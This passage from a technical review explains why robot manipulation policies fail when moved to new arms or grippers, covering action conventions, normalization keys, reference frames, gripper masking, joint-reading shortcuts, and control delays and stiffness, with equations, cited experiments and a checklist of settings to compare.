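In the worst case, when the errors all push the same way, that factor is 38 for a chunk of 60 targets and 1 for chunk-wise steps. An engineer can't simply switch a finished policy to the better convention, because its outputs only make sense under the convention it trained with.

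A relative step can also mean either the movement the operator commanded or the movement the hand then made. Arms often fall short of a command, by amounts that vary from arm to arm. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to sweep a cloth using commands recorded on a UR5, then ran it on a Franka. The hand didn't reach far enough, and the policy never succeeded. When they replayed UR5 commands directly on the Franka, the average position error was between 116 and 170 mm, depending on the task.

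Lee and colleagues then trained the policy on how far the hand had actually moved. They added a small linear model that converts a desired movement $\Delta p$ into a Franka command, $\hat u = W\Delta p + b$. Fitting this model takes about a minute of random motion on the new robot, and the model keeps adjusting during the task. The policy succeeded in 92% of attempts with the linear model and in none without it, when the hand again stopped short.

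Matching every setting is necessary, but even then two copies of the same robot can move differently when given the same command. Another policy trained on recorded commands fell from 98% success on its original Franka to 18% on a second one with the same controller software. Lee and colleagues suspect wear, manufacturing differences and details such as cable tension.

### Reference frames and rotations

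A relative step needs a frame to define its directions. *RealDexUMI* (2026), which describes a robot hand that people wear to record demonstrations, computes each target as

$$T_{\text{target}} = T_{\text{current}}\,\Delta T,$$

where $T_{\text{current}}$ is the hand's pose and $\Delta T$ the policy's output. With the output on the right, the step follows the hand's own axes. If the software multiplies in the opposite order, the step follows the axes of the robot's base.

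Suppose the gripper points straight down at a cup, and the policy commands a movement of 3 cm along the fingers in the hand's frame. This should lower the gripper, but a controller that reads the same numbers in a base frame whose third axis points up will raise it by 3 cm. The error changes direction as the wrist turns, which distinguishes this fault from a base mounted at the wrong angle, where every movement is off by the same angle regardless of the wrist's orientation. LAP-3B's prompt names the frame, so its operator also has to make sure the prompt names the correct one.

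Rotation has several common formats. Three numbers may represent successive turns about three axes, or a single axis multiplied by an angle. For small turns the two formats give nearly the same numbers, so a robot using the wrong format may pass a simple test of small turns and then tilt the wrong way when it pours.

Even a single rotation format can have variants. A turn of 350° about one axis leaves an object in the same orientation as a turn of 10° about the opposite axis. Some conversion code keeps the larger angle, and some replaces it with the smaller one. Choi and colleagues initially used the second variant with OpenVLA-OFT, a policy trained with the first. Success fell from 97% to 83% on LIBERO-Goal and from 95% to 56% on LIBERO-Long, two task suites from a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation. Because the policy still succeeded more than half the time, a team could easily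 miss the mismatch and blame the model or the new robot.

### Units and scaling

Command names don't reliably indicate units. Lee and colleagues note that the "Cartesian velocity" command in the DROID software is a displacement rescaled to between −1 and 1. Someone who took the name literally would send values in metres per second.

The arm barely moves if the action scale is too small and overshoots if it is too large. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), a simulated test of seven VLAs, the small policy SmolVLA collided with something in 66 of 68 scenarios. The study suggests that the arm overshot because the action scale was wrong. But all seven VLAs failed even under easy conditions, and the simulator's images differed from their training images, so scale is only one possible cause.

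Normalization makes scale errors harder to spot because the policy's output no longer shows physical units. Besides the two methods described earlier, *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) lists scaling by the minimum and maximum. Converting the output back requires the inverse of the method used to normalize the policy's actions, with the same statistics. Software usually selects these with a key that names a dataset's record.

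Tai studies what happens when the key is wrong, starting from a definition of the policy that a robot really executes:

$$\Pi_{\text{exec}} = (f_\theta,\ \mathcal I,\ \mathcal Z,\ \mathcal U_k,\ \mathcal C)$$

A policy set-up includes the trained network $f_\theta$, the processing of images and instructions $\mathcal I$, and the format of the network's scaled output $\mathcal Z$. It also includes the unnormalizer $\mathcal U_k$, where $k$ is the key, and the controller's conventions $\mathcal C$, such as the meaning of the gripper number and the control rate. Two set-ups count as the same policy only if they would issue the same physical actions, with the same probabilities, after every possible history of observations.

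In the percentile formula from earlier, $U(z) = q_{01} + z(q_{99} - q_{01})$, $z$ runs from 0 to 1 over the main part of the range. A mask can exempt some numbers, often the gripper's, which then pass through unchanged. If $c$ marks the correct statistics and $w$ the wrong ones, the error in each scaled number is

$$\Delta(z) = \left(q_{01}^{w} - q_{01}^{c}\right) + z\left[\left(q_{99}^{w} - q_{01}^{w}\right) - \left(q_{99}^{c} - q_{01}^{c}\right)\right].$$

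If the policy outputs $z = 0.8$ and the correct range is −2 to 2 cm, the step is $-2 + 0.8 \times 4 = 1.2$ cm. With a wrong range of −5 to 5 cm, the step is $-5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 3$ cm, which is 1.8 cm too far. If the robot executes five such steps before taking a new image, the hand travels 15 cm instead of 6 cm, an error of 9 cm, or about the width of a cup.

Both of these ranges are centred on zero, so an output of 0.5 still keeps the hand where it is. A wrong range of −1 to 5 cm would turn the same output into a movement of 2 cm per step. If the hand creeps steadily in one direction when it should be still, that is a sign that the range is off-centre.

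Some systems scale $z$ from −1 to 1 instead, with the inverse

$$U(z) = q_{01} + \frac{z+1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01}).$$

In such a system, an output of $z = 0$ holds the hand still when the range is centred on zero. Software that applies the 0-to-1 formula to the same output moves the hand 2 cm backward, the lower end of the correct range. An output of −1 becomes −6 cm, three times the correct step of −2 cm. These errors can occur even when the statistics file is correct.

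#### Tai's check and the replay test

Because the error depends only on $z$ and the two sets of statistics, engineers can calculate it without running the policy or moving a robot. Tai's check, ExecSpec, normalizes recorded physical actions with the intended key, decodes them with both keys, and compares the results. It reports the average and largest differences, which axes they affect, and whether the masks or gripper values disagree.

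To see whether such errors matter, Tai replayed demonstrations in LIBERO from their original starting positions and changed only the key. The wrong keys came from related parts of the same project, so someone could plausibly pick them by mistake. Tai kept only the demonstrations that succeeded with the correct key, so the baseline is 100% by construction.

One wrong statistics key reduced success from 28 of 28 demonstrations to 2 on LIBERO-Goal, and from 26 of 26 to 0 on LIBERO-Spatial. When Tai moved the statistics only a quarter of the way toward that key's values, success fell to 17 of 28 and 9 of 26. On LIBERO's other two suites, every wrong key left at most one success. The gripper values didn't change in any of these tests, so errors in position and rotation were enough to cause the failures.

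The calculated error only roughly predicted how much performance dropped. On LIBERO-Goal, the key with the smallest average error (0.132 in the benchmark's scaled units) left 5 successes, while one with a larger error (0.152) left 8. Among replays with an average error below 0.05, 29% still failed, so accepting any error below a chosen threshold would be unwise. If the statistics are supposed to be identical, any difference should stop the deployment, and comparing the files will reveal one. Tai's calculation is more useful when the statistics are supposed to differ slightly, for instance after someone has recomputed them from a larger dataset.

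Replay can't show how a live policy would cope, because the recorded actions continue regardless of where the hand has gone. A live policy sees the hand in the next image and can change its output. Suppose it commands a fraction $f$ of the remaining distance $d$ at each step, and the wrong key multiplies the step by $s$. The distance left is then

$$d_{\text{next}} = (1 - s f)\,d.$$

With the ranges from the example, $s$ is 2.5. If the policy commands half the remaining distance at each step, the hand overshoots by a quarter of that distance and soon settles on the target. If it commands the whole distance, the hand overshoots by one and a half times the distance, and each swing is wider than the last.

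A constant offset is harder for a policy to correct. With the range of −1 to 5 cm and $f = 0.5$, the hand stops 2.7 cm past the target, where the policy's command to move back cancels the offset.

Tai's replays show that a wrong key can ruin a sequence of actions that would otherwise have succeeded. The failure rates don't predict how often live policies would fail, because a live policy might recover from some errors and make others worse. Tai also included no tests on hardware, where a wrong step can push a gripper into a table.

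### Gripper sign and range

The gripper number needs its own check because opposite conventions for open and closed can both look valid. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) uses 0 for fully closed and 1 for fully open. Under that policy, a gripper with the opposite convention would reach a cup with its fingers closed and open them when it should grasp. Tai's check can miss this fault because the reversal may happen in the controller, after unnormalization.

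Mismatched ranges are less obvious. If a controller expects −1 for closed and 1 for open, but the policy's outputs run from 0 to 1, the gripper never closes more than halfway, so it may hold a wide box but drop a pen.

The same fraction also means different widths on different grippers. Half open is 42.5 mm on the Robotiq 2F-85 but 30 mm on a gripper that opens to 60 mm. At half open, a 40 mm block fits between the first gripper's fingers but is too wide for the second's.

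### Control rate and replanning

If commands are velocities, the distance moved depends on how long the controller holds each one. A command of 10 cm per second moves the hand 1 cm when the controller receives 10 commands a second, and 2 cm when it receives five. If the new robot's command rate differs from the old one's, its path may have the right shape but the wrong size.

Relative positions can fail in the opposite way. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained at 15 commands a second and ran it at 30. The arm had half as long to carry out each command, so it didn't reach far enough, and the success rate dropped by 48%. With their converter, the robot kept its success rate and finished the task in 8.1 seconds instead of 12.4. A higher rate can therefore be useful, but only if something compensates for the shorter steps.

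The number of actions a robot executes before replanning can be set separately from the chunk length, which is the number of actions the policy predicts at once. Feng and colleagues trained policies to predict 60 targets, covering two seconds, and varied how many the robot executed before replanning. Relative commands worked best with fewer steps and absolute commands with more, so their main experiments used 30 steps for relative commands and 60 for absolute ones. Drift builds up when a robot executes many relative steps without a new image.

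In a marker-picking experiment, Lee and colleagues executed the first four of every 16 predicted actions before replanning. Executing all 16 cut the success rate to 5%, whereas replanning after every action caused long pauses. A robot that executes too many actions before replanning continues along an outdated path after a missed grasp, while one that executes too few moves in short bursts.

Some systems avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while the arm is still moving. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) warn in *FluxVLA Engine* that this can make the arm jump where one chunk meets the next. They also note that correctly unnormalized actions may still exceed the robot's motion limits, so their software can adjust the trajectory before the robot executes it.

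### When the arm can't follow the hand's path

End-effector commands avoid many differences between arms, but some arm still has to put the hand in the commanded pose. *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) breaks down the pose of the tool as

$$T(q) = T^{\text{root}}\, F(q)\, T^{\text{tool}},$$

where $T^{\text{root}}$ gives the position and orientation of the arm's base, $F(q)$ is the forward kinematics for joint angles $q$, and $T^{\text{tool}}$ is the offset from the arm's mounting plate to the tool. Suppose engineers fit a gripper that is 4 cm longer but keep the old offset. The software will then place the fingertips 4 cm too low whenever the gripper points down. If the target is on a table, the gripper will hit it.

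Even with correct offsets, a target may be out of reach, or reachable only by bending a joint past its limit. Domae and colleagues warn that replaying a hand's path on an arm of a different length can cause a collision as well as a missed target. *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization* trains an arm on another robot's target only if an inverse-kinematics solver finds joint angles within the arm's limits. This can exclude reachable targets, because a numerical solver can miss a solution. A successful search covers only that one pose, so the arm may still hit something on the way or be unable to move smoothly from the previous target.

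Commands become harder to follow as an arm nears the limit of its reach, because the elbow must turn further to pull the hand in by the same distance. The two-link arm with 30 cm links, described earlier, can reach 60 cm. When its elbow is bent at a right angle, pulling the hand 1 cm toward the base requires the elbow to turn by less than 3°. When the arm is fully stretched, the same movement requires 21°. At 15 commands a second, the elbow would have to turn at more than 300° a second to finish that movement before the next command.

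A posture in which the hand loses a direction of movement, such as a fully straight arm, is called a singularity. According to *MimicIK* (2026), standard numerical solvers often make the joints jump near singularities, or switch abruptly from one arm posture to another. Software can limit the jumps by damping the calculation. If $J$ is the matrix that relates joint speeds to hand speeds, a damped solver uses

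$$J^{+} = J^\top \left(J J^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ slows the joints but lets the hand fall behind its target. Near the edge of the workspace, this lag may look like a fault in the policy even though the policy's outputs are correct.

Several arm postures can also put the hand in the same pose. The two-link arm can reach most points with its elbow on either side, and a seven-joint arm has even more possible postures. If the solver switches postures partway through a task, the elbow may sweep across the table while the hand barely moves. A policy that controls only the hand cannot choose which posture the solver uses.

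Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSteer*, measured how much this lack of control over the arm can reduce performance. They trained policies on demonstrations from a simulated gripper floating without an arm, then ran them on nine simulated arms with the same gripper and wrist camera. Average success fell from 90% in open space to 35.7% with obstacles around the arm, where collisions occurred in 57.6% of attempts.

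They then changed how the policy generates its actions. It normally starts from random numbers and refines them over several rounds. The new software converts the result of each round into joint angles for the target arm and nudges the arm away from obstacles, while keeping the hand close to its intended path. This raised success to 64.2% and cut collisions to 11.5% without retraining. The method requires the obstacles' positions, which are easier to get in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

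### Four arms and one policy

Cui and colleagues trained a single policy on demonstrations from a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached, then ran it on four real robots: a Stretch mobile robot, a Franka, an XArm 6 and a UR3e. The robots carried a matching gripper and phone. The team changed only the gripper's mount and the inverse-kinematics controller for each robot.

The policy outputs relative hand movements and a gripper opening. Its instruction is a point in space where the gripper should make contact. A person or a vision-language model picks this point in the first image. As the hand moves, the software uses forward kinematics to update the point's position relative to the camera. A wrong camera offset on a new arm could therefore shift the goal as well as the movement.

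The policy picked up unfamiliar objects in 83% of attempts on the Stretch, 79% on the Franka, 83% on the XArm and 70% on the UR3e. Teams at three other institutions ran the same policy and got broadly similar results. Cui and colleagues attribute the UR3e's lower score to its short forward reach. That is plausible, but each of the three fixed arms was tested only 100 times, and the reported margins of error for the UR3e (15 points) and the Franka (11 points) overlap. A count of the failures in which the solver found no solution would be better evidence.

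If reach is the cause, retraining would be an inefficient fix, and moving the UR3e's base closer to the objects might help more. An engineer can estimate the benefit beforehand by running recorded hand paths through the new arm's solver with the base in different places.

Cui and colleagues also made a phone app that displays the policy's next target position, so that a person can move the phone there by hand. This can check the policy's directions and distances without a robot, but it can't test the arm's kinematics.

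### Settings to compare before the first motion

Published papers often leave out some of the settings. Domae and colleagues examined nine groups of methods and couldn't find enough detail about setup or calibration for three of them. Li and colleagues reduce the problem by storing the normalization statistics and full configuration with the weights.

A written list can still miss an error in the code. Choi and colleagues found their errors by comparing intermediate values with those from the original software. Engineers moving a policy can do the same. They can feed one recorded observation to both the old and new software and compare the values after each conversion, up to the point where the robots are meant to differ.

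The following table adds the new arm's geometry to Tai's list of settings. Once the settings match, engineers should freeze them, because changing any of them later can create a different executable policy. Engineers can do all the checks before the robot moves under its own power.

| Setting | What to record | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and software | Checkpoint hash, code version | Compare with the tested set-up |
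| Command type | Joint angles or hand pose, order of the numbers, joint zeros and signs | Turn each joint by hand, if the arm allows it, and watch its reading |
| Absolute or relative | Starting point of each step, and whether it means commanded or achieved motion | Decode a recorded chunk and plot the path |
| Reference frames | Base position, hand axes, offset to the fingertips | Calculate the fingertip position and measure it with a ruler |
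| Rotation | Format, order of axes, range of angles | Convert several large turns with both programs |
| Units and scaling | Physical units, key, hash of the statistics, formula, mask | Run Tai's check, then decode an output that should mean no movement |
| Gripper | Values for open and closed, width in millimetres | Decode a recorded grasp and see when the fingers close |
| Control rate | Commands per second, how long each one lasts | Calculate the hand's speed and compare it with the demonstrations |
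| Replanning | Chunk length, number of actions executed | Count the actions sent between two predictions |
| Inverse kinematics | Solver, damping, joint limits, preferred posture | Run recorded hand paths through the solver and look for gaps and jumps |

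## Checking what the policy sees and senses of its own body

A robot can fail even when every control setting is right, because its camera images differ from those in the training data. Much of the problem comes from the wrist camera, since the gripper fills so much of its view. Even a dataset as varied as DROID contains only one gripper, so nothing in training pushes the policy to distinguish the fingers from the scene, and with a new gripper, every frame from the wrist camera looks different from the training data.

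Removing the wrist camera is a poor solution. When Piseno and colleagues trained π0.5 on DROID's external view alone, it averaged 36.5% task progress on the original robot, compared with 89.3% with both cameras. Their method, Cloak, keeps the wrist view but hides the gripper in it.

### Hiding the gripper

Cloak's software poses 3D models of the gripper's parts using the joint readings and projects them into the wrist camera's image. The pixels they cover form the mask. This method doesn't use a segmentation network, which could mistake an object for a finger, but it needs an accurate camera position. For each DROID episode, the team searched for the camera position that best aligned the rendered gripper with the pixels that stayed dark and still.

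A mask with a fixed outline would still reveal which gripper the robot has, so during training the software randomly adds one or two rounded bars to the mask's edge and cuts one or two discs out of the mask. Since the cuts could expose the real gripper, the software first covers the gripper with a shifted copy of the same image.

The vision encoder then has to ignore the masked area. Normally, each of its 256 image patches draws information from all the others through attention, a weighted average. With Cloak, the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ is

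$$w_{ij} = \frac{m_j\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\,e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$, and $m_j$ is 0 if the mask covers most of patch $j$ and 1 otherwise. With zero weight, a masked patch contributes nothing to the others. The later layers, which combine images with the instruction, also exclude masked patches.

On a new robot, the software masks the new end effector without the random changes and converts joint readings and commands through the fingertips, as described earlier. For the Sharpa, a five-fingered hand, the thumb and middle finger stand in for the gripper's two jaws. The policy's single gripper number moves the whole hand between preset open and closed shapes. The software gives the policy the distance between the two fingertips as the gripper opening.

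Piseno and colleagues tested four kinds of task: putting an object in a container, taking one out, moving one next to another, and folding or unfolding a towel. Each kind had 12 set-ups, so each method had 48 trials on each body. They mounted the UMI gripper and the Sharpa hand on the original Franka arm. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot finished the whole task.

| Body | π0.5-DROID with fingertip conversion | LAP | Cloak, fixed mask shape | Cloak, new body's outline added | Cloak |
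|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Robotiq gripper | 77.1 (no conversion needed) | 75.0 | 70.8 | 64.6 | 75.0 |
| UMI gripper | 37.5 | 31.2 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 68.8 |
| YAM arm and gripper | 43.8 | 29.2 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| Sharpa hand | 16.7 | 31.2 | 39.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

Standard errors are about seven points. Masking reduced performance little or not at all on the original gripper and added 27 to 46 points on the new bodies, far more than chance would explain. The evidence for the random shapes is weaker. Their gain is clear only on the hand, at 23 points, and they added just six points on the UMI gripper.

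In the hand test, the team used the Sharpa as a two-fingered gripper and built a camera mount that put its fingers roughly where the old gripper had appeared in the image. Results may be worse if the camera isn't positioned to match the old view. The mask can also hide part of an object close to the fingers.

### Earlier methods that repaint the robot

*Mirage* left the policy unchanged and edited the images it received at run time. The software cut the new robot out of each frame, filled the hole, and pasted in a rendering of the source robot with its hand in the same pose. This worked well for simple tasks but depended on accurate alignment. With an alignment error of about 30 pixels, success at putting a toy tiger in a bowl fell from 90% to 50%.

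*Shadow* (Lepert, Doshi and Bohg, 2025) covers both robots' outlines in solid black instead of trying to make the images realistic. It does this in training and at run time, so that the images match. On a simulated stacking task, the policy succeeded 97% of the time on each of two new arms. With only the robot actually present blacked out, it succeeded 94% of the time on the source arm but at most 2% on the new ones. A policy can evidently come to depend on a robot's outline alone, which is why Cloak uses random shapes.

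Shadow needs a new policy for every target robot. Random camera calibration errors of around 1 cm and 5° cut its success rate with a hexagonal block from 76% to 16%.

*UniLatent* (2026) compared training a policy on edited images with training it on image features. The researchers rendered pairs of images showing two robots with their hands in the same pose, and trained an encoder to give both images the same internal features. One policy learned directly from these features, and another learned from pictures of the target robot decoded from them. Across six pairings of task and new arm, the policy trained on features averaged 76.0% success, compared with 44.5% for the one trained on pictures. The decoded pictures had errors around the wrist, the gripper opening and the object, where a grasping policy most needs detail. Both versions need a model of the target robot before training, but Cloak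 doesn't.

### Appearance or action representation

These results bear on whether failed transfers are due to the gripper's appearance, as Piseno and colleagues argue, or to the way most VLAs represent actions in training, as Zha and colleagues argue.

Piseno and colleagues' best evidence is the comparison between the first and last columns of their table, because those two policies differ only in masking. Other experiments support their conclusion. *Mirage* tested policies that received the exact positions of objects instead of images. They stacked blocks in 95% of attempts on the original Franka arm and in 94 to 96% after being moved to five other arms with the same gripper. In *UniLatent*, the arms shared a command format, a task and a camera, yet an ordinary image-based policy succeeded 80 to 97% of the time on its own arm and only 0 to 5% on the others. That policy used only an external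 camera, so the problem isn't confined to wrist views. Piseno and colleagues left their external camera unmasked because it mattered little to their policy, but a policy that relies on it more may need that view masked too.

All of these experiments converted the commands first. π0.5-DROID scored zero without conversion on Zha and colleagues' YAM and altered Franka, but with fingertip conversion it scored 44% on Piseno and colleagues' YAM and 38% on the Franka with the UMI gripper. The tasks and cameras also differed, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to conversion.

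Zha and colleagues' key comparison is between policies with the same architecture and data but different action representations. Their YAM had no wrist camera, so an unfamiliar gripper in the wrist view can't explain why the other policies failed on it. But the missing wrist image was itself a change, and the new arm was still visible in the external view. LAP did poorly on all three new bodies in the table, but this result is also inconclusive, because Piseno and colleagues had to write some of its control code for those bodies and LAP differs from Cloak in much more than masking.

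The two causes may not be separable. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) changed the reference frame in which a policy expresses its actions, which helped most when the camera or the robot's starting pose had moved. So changing a policy's outputs can fix part of what looks like a visual failure. *XEWorld* (2026) found a similar link in learned simulators, which render robots they weren't trained on better when commands are given as image-like maps than as joint angles.

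An experiment to separate the effects of appearance and action representation would train four policies on the same data, using either LAP's sentences or conventional action codes, each with and without Cloak's mask. All four would use the same fingertip conversion and run on robots with wrist cameras, including at least one whose gripper looks very different from the original. If appearance is the main obstacle, masking should help both representations, and the sentences should add little once the gripper is hidden. If representation is the main obstacle, the sentences should keep most of their advantage when the gripper is masked. The experiment would need more trials per condition than either study ran, because with 48 in each of the four groups, the standard error on the interaction between the two changes is about 14 percentage points.

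*Mirage* has a small version of this design, although it corrected coordinate frames instead of changing how the policy learned actions. The researchers swapped the gripper on a Franka whose policy used a wrist camera. Only repainting the gripper or only correcting the frames gave at most 10% success, while doing both gave 40 to 80%. Either fault alone was enough to make most attempts fail, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more for that robot. I read the evidence as favouring command conversion first, since it is mostly geometry, and then treating appearance as the most likely remaining problem.

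### Shortcuts through joint readings

Joint readings can mislead a policy even when the images are fine. In demonstrations, the arm's posture often predicts the next movement well, so a policy can learn to rely on posture and make little use of the images. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) found that images had little influence when the robot switched from one motion to another.

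Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, traced one such shortcut in a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. In the original demonstrations, the robot started in one pose when the apple was on its left and another when the apple was on its right. The policy tended to choose a hand based on the robot's starting pose instead of the apple's position.

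To measure this, they added up how much movement the policy commanded on each side early in the attempt, $A_R$ for the right and $A_L$ for the left:

$$H = \frac{A_R - A_L}{A_R + A_L}$$

A score of 1 means only the right side moves, and −1 means only the left side does. Suppose the score averages 0.6 with the apple on the right and −0.2 with it on the left. The midpoint, 0.2, measures the bias toward the right hand regardless of the apple's position. Half the difference, 0.4, measures how strongly the apple's position affects the choice of hand.

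Jung and Park then collected new demonstrations from eight starting poses, placing the apple on the left in some demonstrations and on the right in others for every pose. Average success over six test poses rose from 5.8% to 63.3% without wrist cameras, and from 14.2% to 72.5% with them. The total number of demonstrations stayed about the same, so the gain came from breaking the link between the starting pose and the apple's side.

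Some of the bias remained. The study tested nine policies from 17 starting poses, with 20 attempts each. In one pose, a policy reached for an apple on the left with its right hand in 7 of 8 attempts. Setting two right-arm joints to their angles from another pose reduced this to 0 of 4. The reverse swap increased wrong-hand reaches in the other pose from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7, while swapping two different joints made no real difference in either direction. The counts are small, and the study covers one task, one robot and one family of policies, but getting the effect in both directions is good evidence that those joint angles influenced which hand the policy used. Images also had an effect, as hiding the right wrist camera cut wrong-hand attempts from 97% to 41%.

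This matters for transfer because a new body usually starts from a different posture, so its converted joint readings may be rare in the policy's training data. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removed these readings from the policy's input. In generalization tests, success rose from 0% to 85% for changes in height and from 6% to 64% for horizontal changes. But the method relies on two wide-angle wrist cameras, so the policy depends even more on the view that a new gripper disrupts.

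### Tests on recorded images

Engineers can look for these faults with the robot switched off. They run the policy on recorded observations from the source robot, change one thing in the input, run it again, and compare the two action chunks in centimetres and degrees. Policies like π0.5 build each chunk from random noise, so both runs should start from the same noise. Repeating the unchanged input with different noise shows how much the actions normally vary, which helps engineers judge whether a difference is large enough to matter.

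The gripper is the easiest thing to change. An engineer can recolour it, mask it, or paste a rendering of the new gripper over the old one. None of these edits changes the correct movement, so a large change in the policy's output is a warning. Jung and Park caution that a masked image is unfamiliar to the policy, so a rendering is a fairer test than a grey block. They also found that absolute joint targets can hide an effect. Masking the wrist cameras barely altered the targets, but the change was many times larger once they subtracted the robot's current joint angles.

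For the camera test, the engineer records the same scene from a second position. If the external camera moves, one run should hide the wrist view, as *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does, because the policy can otherwise use the unchanged wrist image to compensate for the shifted external one. A second run with both views shows how the robot would behave in use.

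The correct movement depends on the starting pose, so when the pose changes, the engineer should compare which object the hand moves toward and which hand the robot uses. The target should appear on both sides for every pose.

A policy that ignored its cameras would pass the gripper and camera tests, so the engineer also needs to move the target object and confirm that the predicted actions follow it.

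A policy's result on one test is a poor guide to its results on the others. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a simulated benchmark that varies seven aspects of a scene, found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4% of the time with a moved camera and 31.9% with a changed starting pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on the same benchmark, with success rates of 60.9% for the camera and 96.2% for the starting pose. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) was also robust to changes in starting pose, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

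The test a policy fails also suggests what data to collect. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) gave π0.5 a fixed budget of extra demonstrations and varied what they contained. Varied cameras and surroundings helped most with changes in viewpoint and appearance. For a new gripper or arm shape, pairs of demonstrations in which two robots did the same task in the same way helped much more than variety. On real robots, choosing data this way raised success by an average of 22.5 points over training with large unpaired datasets.

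## Weaker motors, delays and faulty joints

Comparing settings and testing recorded images won't reveal a slower connection, softer gains or a worn joint, because these differences appear only once the arm moves. Training on varied images doesn't protect against them either. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on altered images. The extra training raised success with a moved camera from 59.0% to 78.7%, but changed it by at most two percentage points when the fault was in how the arm carried out commands.

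### How a good plan goes wrong

Suppose the hand is 10 cm from a cup, and the policy commands half the remaining distance at each step. Without delay, the hand closes in smoothly. If commands take effect two steps late, the policy has already asked for 15 cm of movement before it sees the hand move at all. The hand travels 7.5 cm past the cup, comes back, and swings several more times before it settles. If $e_n$ is the distance left at step $n$, $f$ the fraction commanded and $d$ the delay in steps, then

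$$e_{n+1} = e_n - f\,e_{n-d},$$

and the hand settles only if $f < 2\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\pi d}{2d+1}\big)$. The limit is 2 with no delay, 0.62 with two steps and 0.24 with six.

A softer arm completes less of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, which lowers the effective $f$. Low stiffness can therefore offset delay. In *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, Han and Niranjani (2026) ran π0 on a simulated Franka Panda, changing the controller's stiffness and delaying its commands. Their results fit this prediction, although they weren't testing it. The table gives success over 200 attempts at picking up groceries, with dashes for untested combinations.

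| Delay | Full stiffness | Three quarters | Two thirds | Half | One third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | – | – | – | 98.5% | – |
| 0.15 s | – | – | – | – | 99.5% |
| 0.2 s | 77% | – | – | 94.5% | – |
| 0.3 s | – | – | 63% | 73% | 88.5% |
| 0.45 s | – | 17.5% | – | 33% | 52% |

Wherever they tested the same delay with several stiffnesses, the softer arm did better.

*Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) reports a similar problem with stiff gains on a real Franka arm. When the arm ran reaching policies trained in simulation, stiff, heavily damped joints tended to vibrate rapidly. The servo was stable when it followed smooth commands, so the vibration came from the loop between servo and policy. Across all the gains tested, 21.8% of runs vibrated when the policy sent 100 commands a second and 5.0% when it sent 10, probably because the slower rate gave the joints time to settle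 between commands.

Lower gains make a joint's position less accurate. The joint stops moving once the spring term in its servo's control law no longer exceeds friction, so it can stop short of its target by up to the friction torque divided by the gain $K_p$. With 1 N·m of friction and a gain of 100 N·m per radian, the error is up to 0.6°, or 6 mm at the end of a 60 cm arm. Halving the gain doubles the error to 12 mm, enough to miss a drawer handle. Lowering the gains to reduce vibration is therefore risky once a policy has been trained.

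Policies also learn to compensate for a slow arm. In LIBERO, the arm completes about 17% of a commanded movement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to command nearly the maximum movement. When Cui, Wang and colleagues sent commands a quarter as often, the arm had time to complete about 64%. The hand overshot, and average success fell from 93% to 15%. Fitting a better motor could also break a policy, because a more responsive arm might overshoot in the same way. Simple scale errors did less harm. Most of the policies lost 4 to 7 percentage points on average when commands came out 5 to 50% too strong or too weak.

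If a weak wrist can't turn the gripper upright before the hand reaches the object, one finger lands on top of the object instead of beside it. If the grasp succeeds, the wrist must also support the object's weight. Holding half a kilogram 15 cm from the joint takes about 0.7 N·m of torque, and a wrist that can't supply this sags until the object tilts and slides out.

A locked joint makes some movements impossible. The controller still uses the other joints to move toward each target, but the hand ends up slightly out of position or at the wrong angle. The next image then shows a situation that never appeared in the demonstrations, so the policy's next command is worse.

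### Delay and moving objects

Delayed commands matter more when the object is moving. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added fixed delays to VLAs in simulation. With the target moving at 10 cm per second, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another.

The target moves only 1 cm in that time, but the robot was already acting on old images. If it executes $H$ actions per chunk and waits $L$ steps for each new one, the average age of the image behind an action is

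$$\frac{H-1}{2} + L \ \text{ steps}.$$

When a policy runs chunks of five actions at 20 actions a second, a 100 ms delay raises the average age of the image behind each action from 100 to 200 ms. Computing new chunks continuously while the arm moves lowers it to 125 ms but requires more frequent computation. Tasks that needed precision suffered most from old images, while tasks that needed continuous motion suffered most from the pauses.

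Real arms can be sensitive to similar delays. The policy in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moved the arm smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms, including 5 ms for the network. When the researchers raised the network's time to 60 ms, the arm jittered markedly and performance dropped.

### Steering a frozen policy toward the new body

Han and Niranjani's method adapts π0 to a body with different dynamics without retraining it or collecting demonstrations. π0 builds each chunk of 50 actions from random noise in ten denoising steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity $v$, which is used to move the noisy chunk $x$ closer to a plausible plan. The network has no input describing the robot's body, so its plans suit the body it was trained on.

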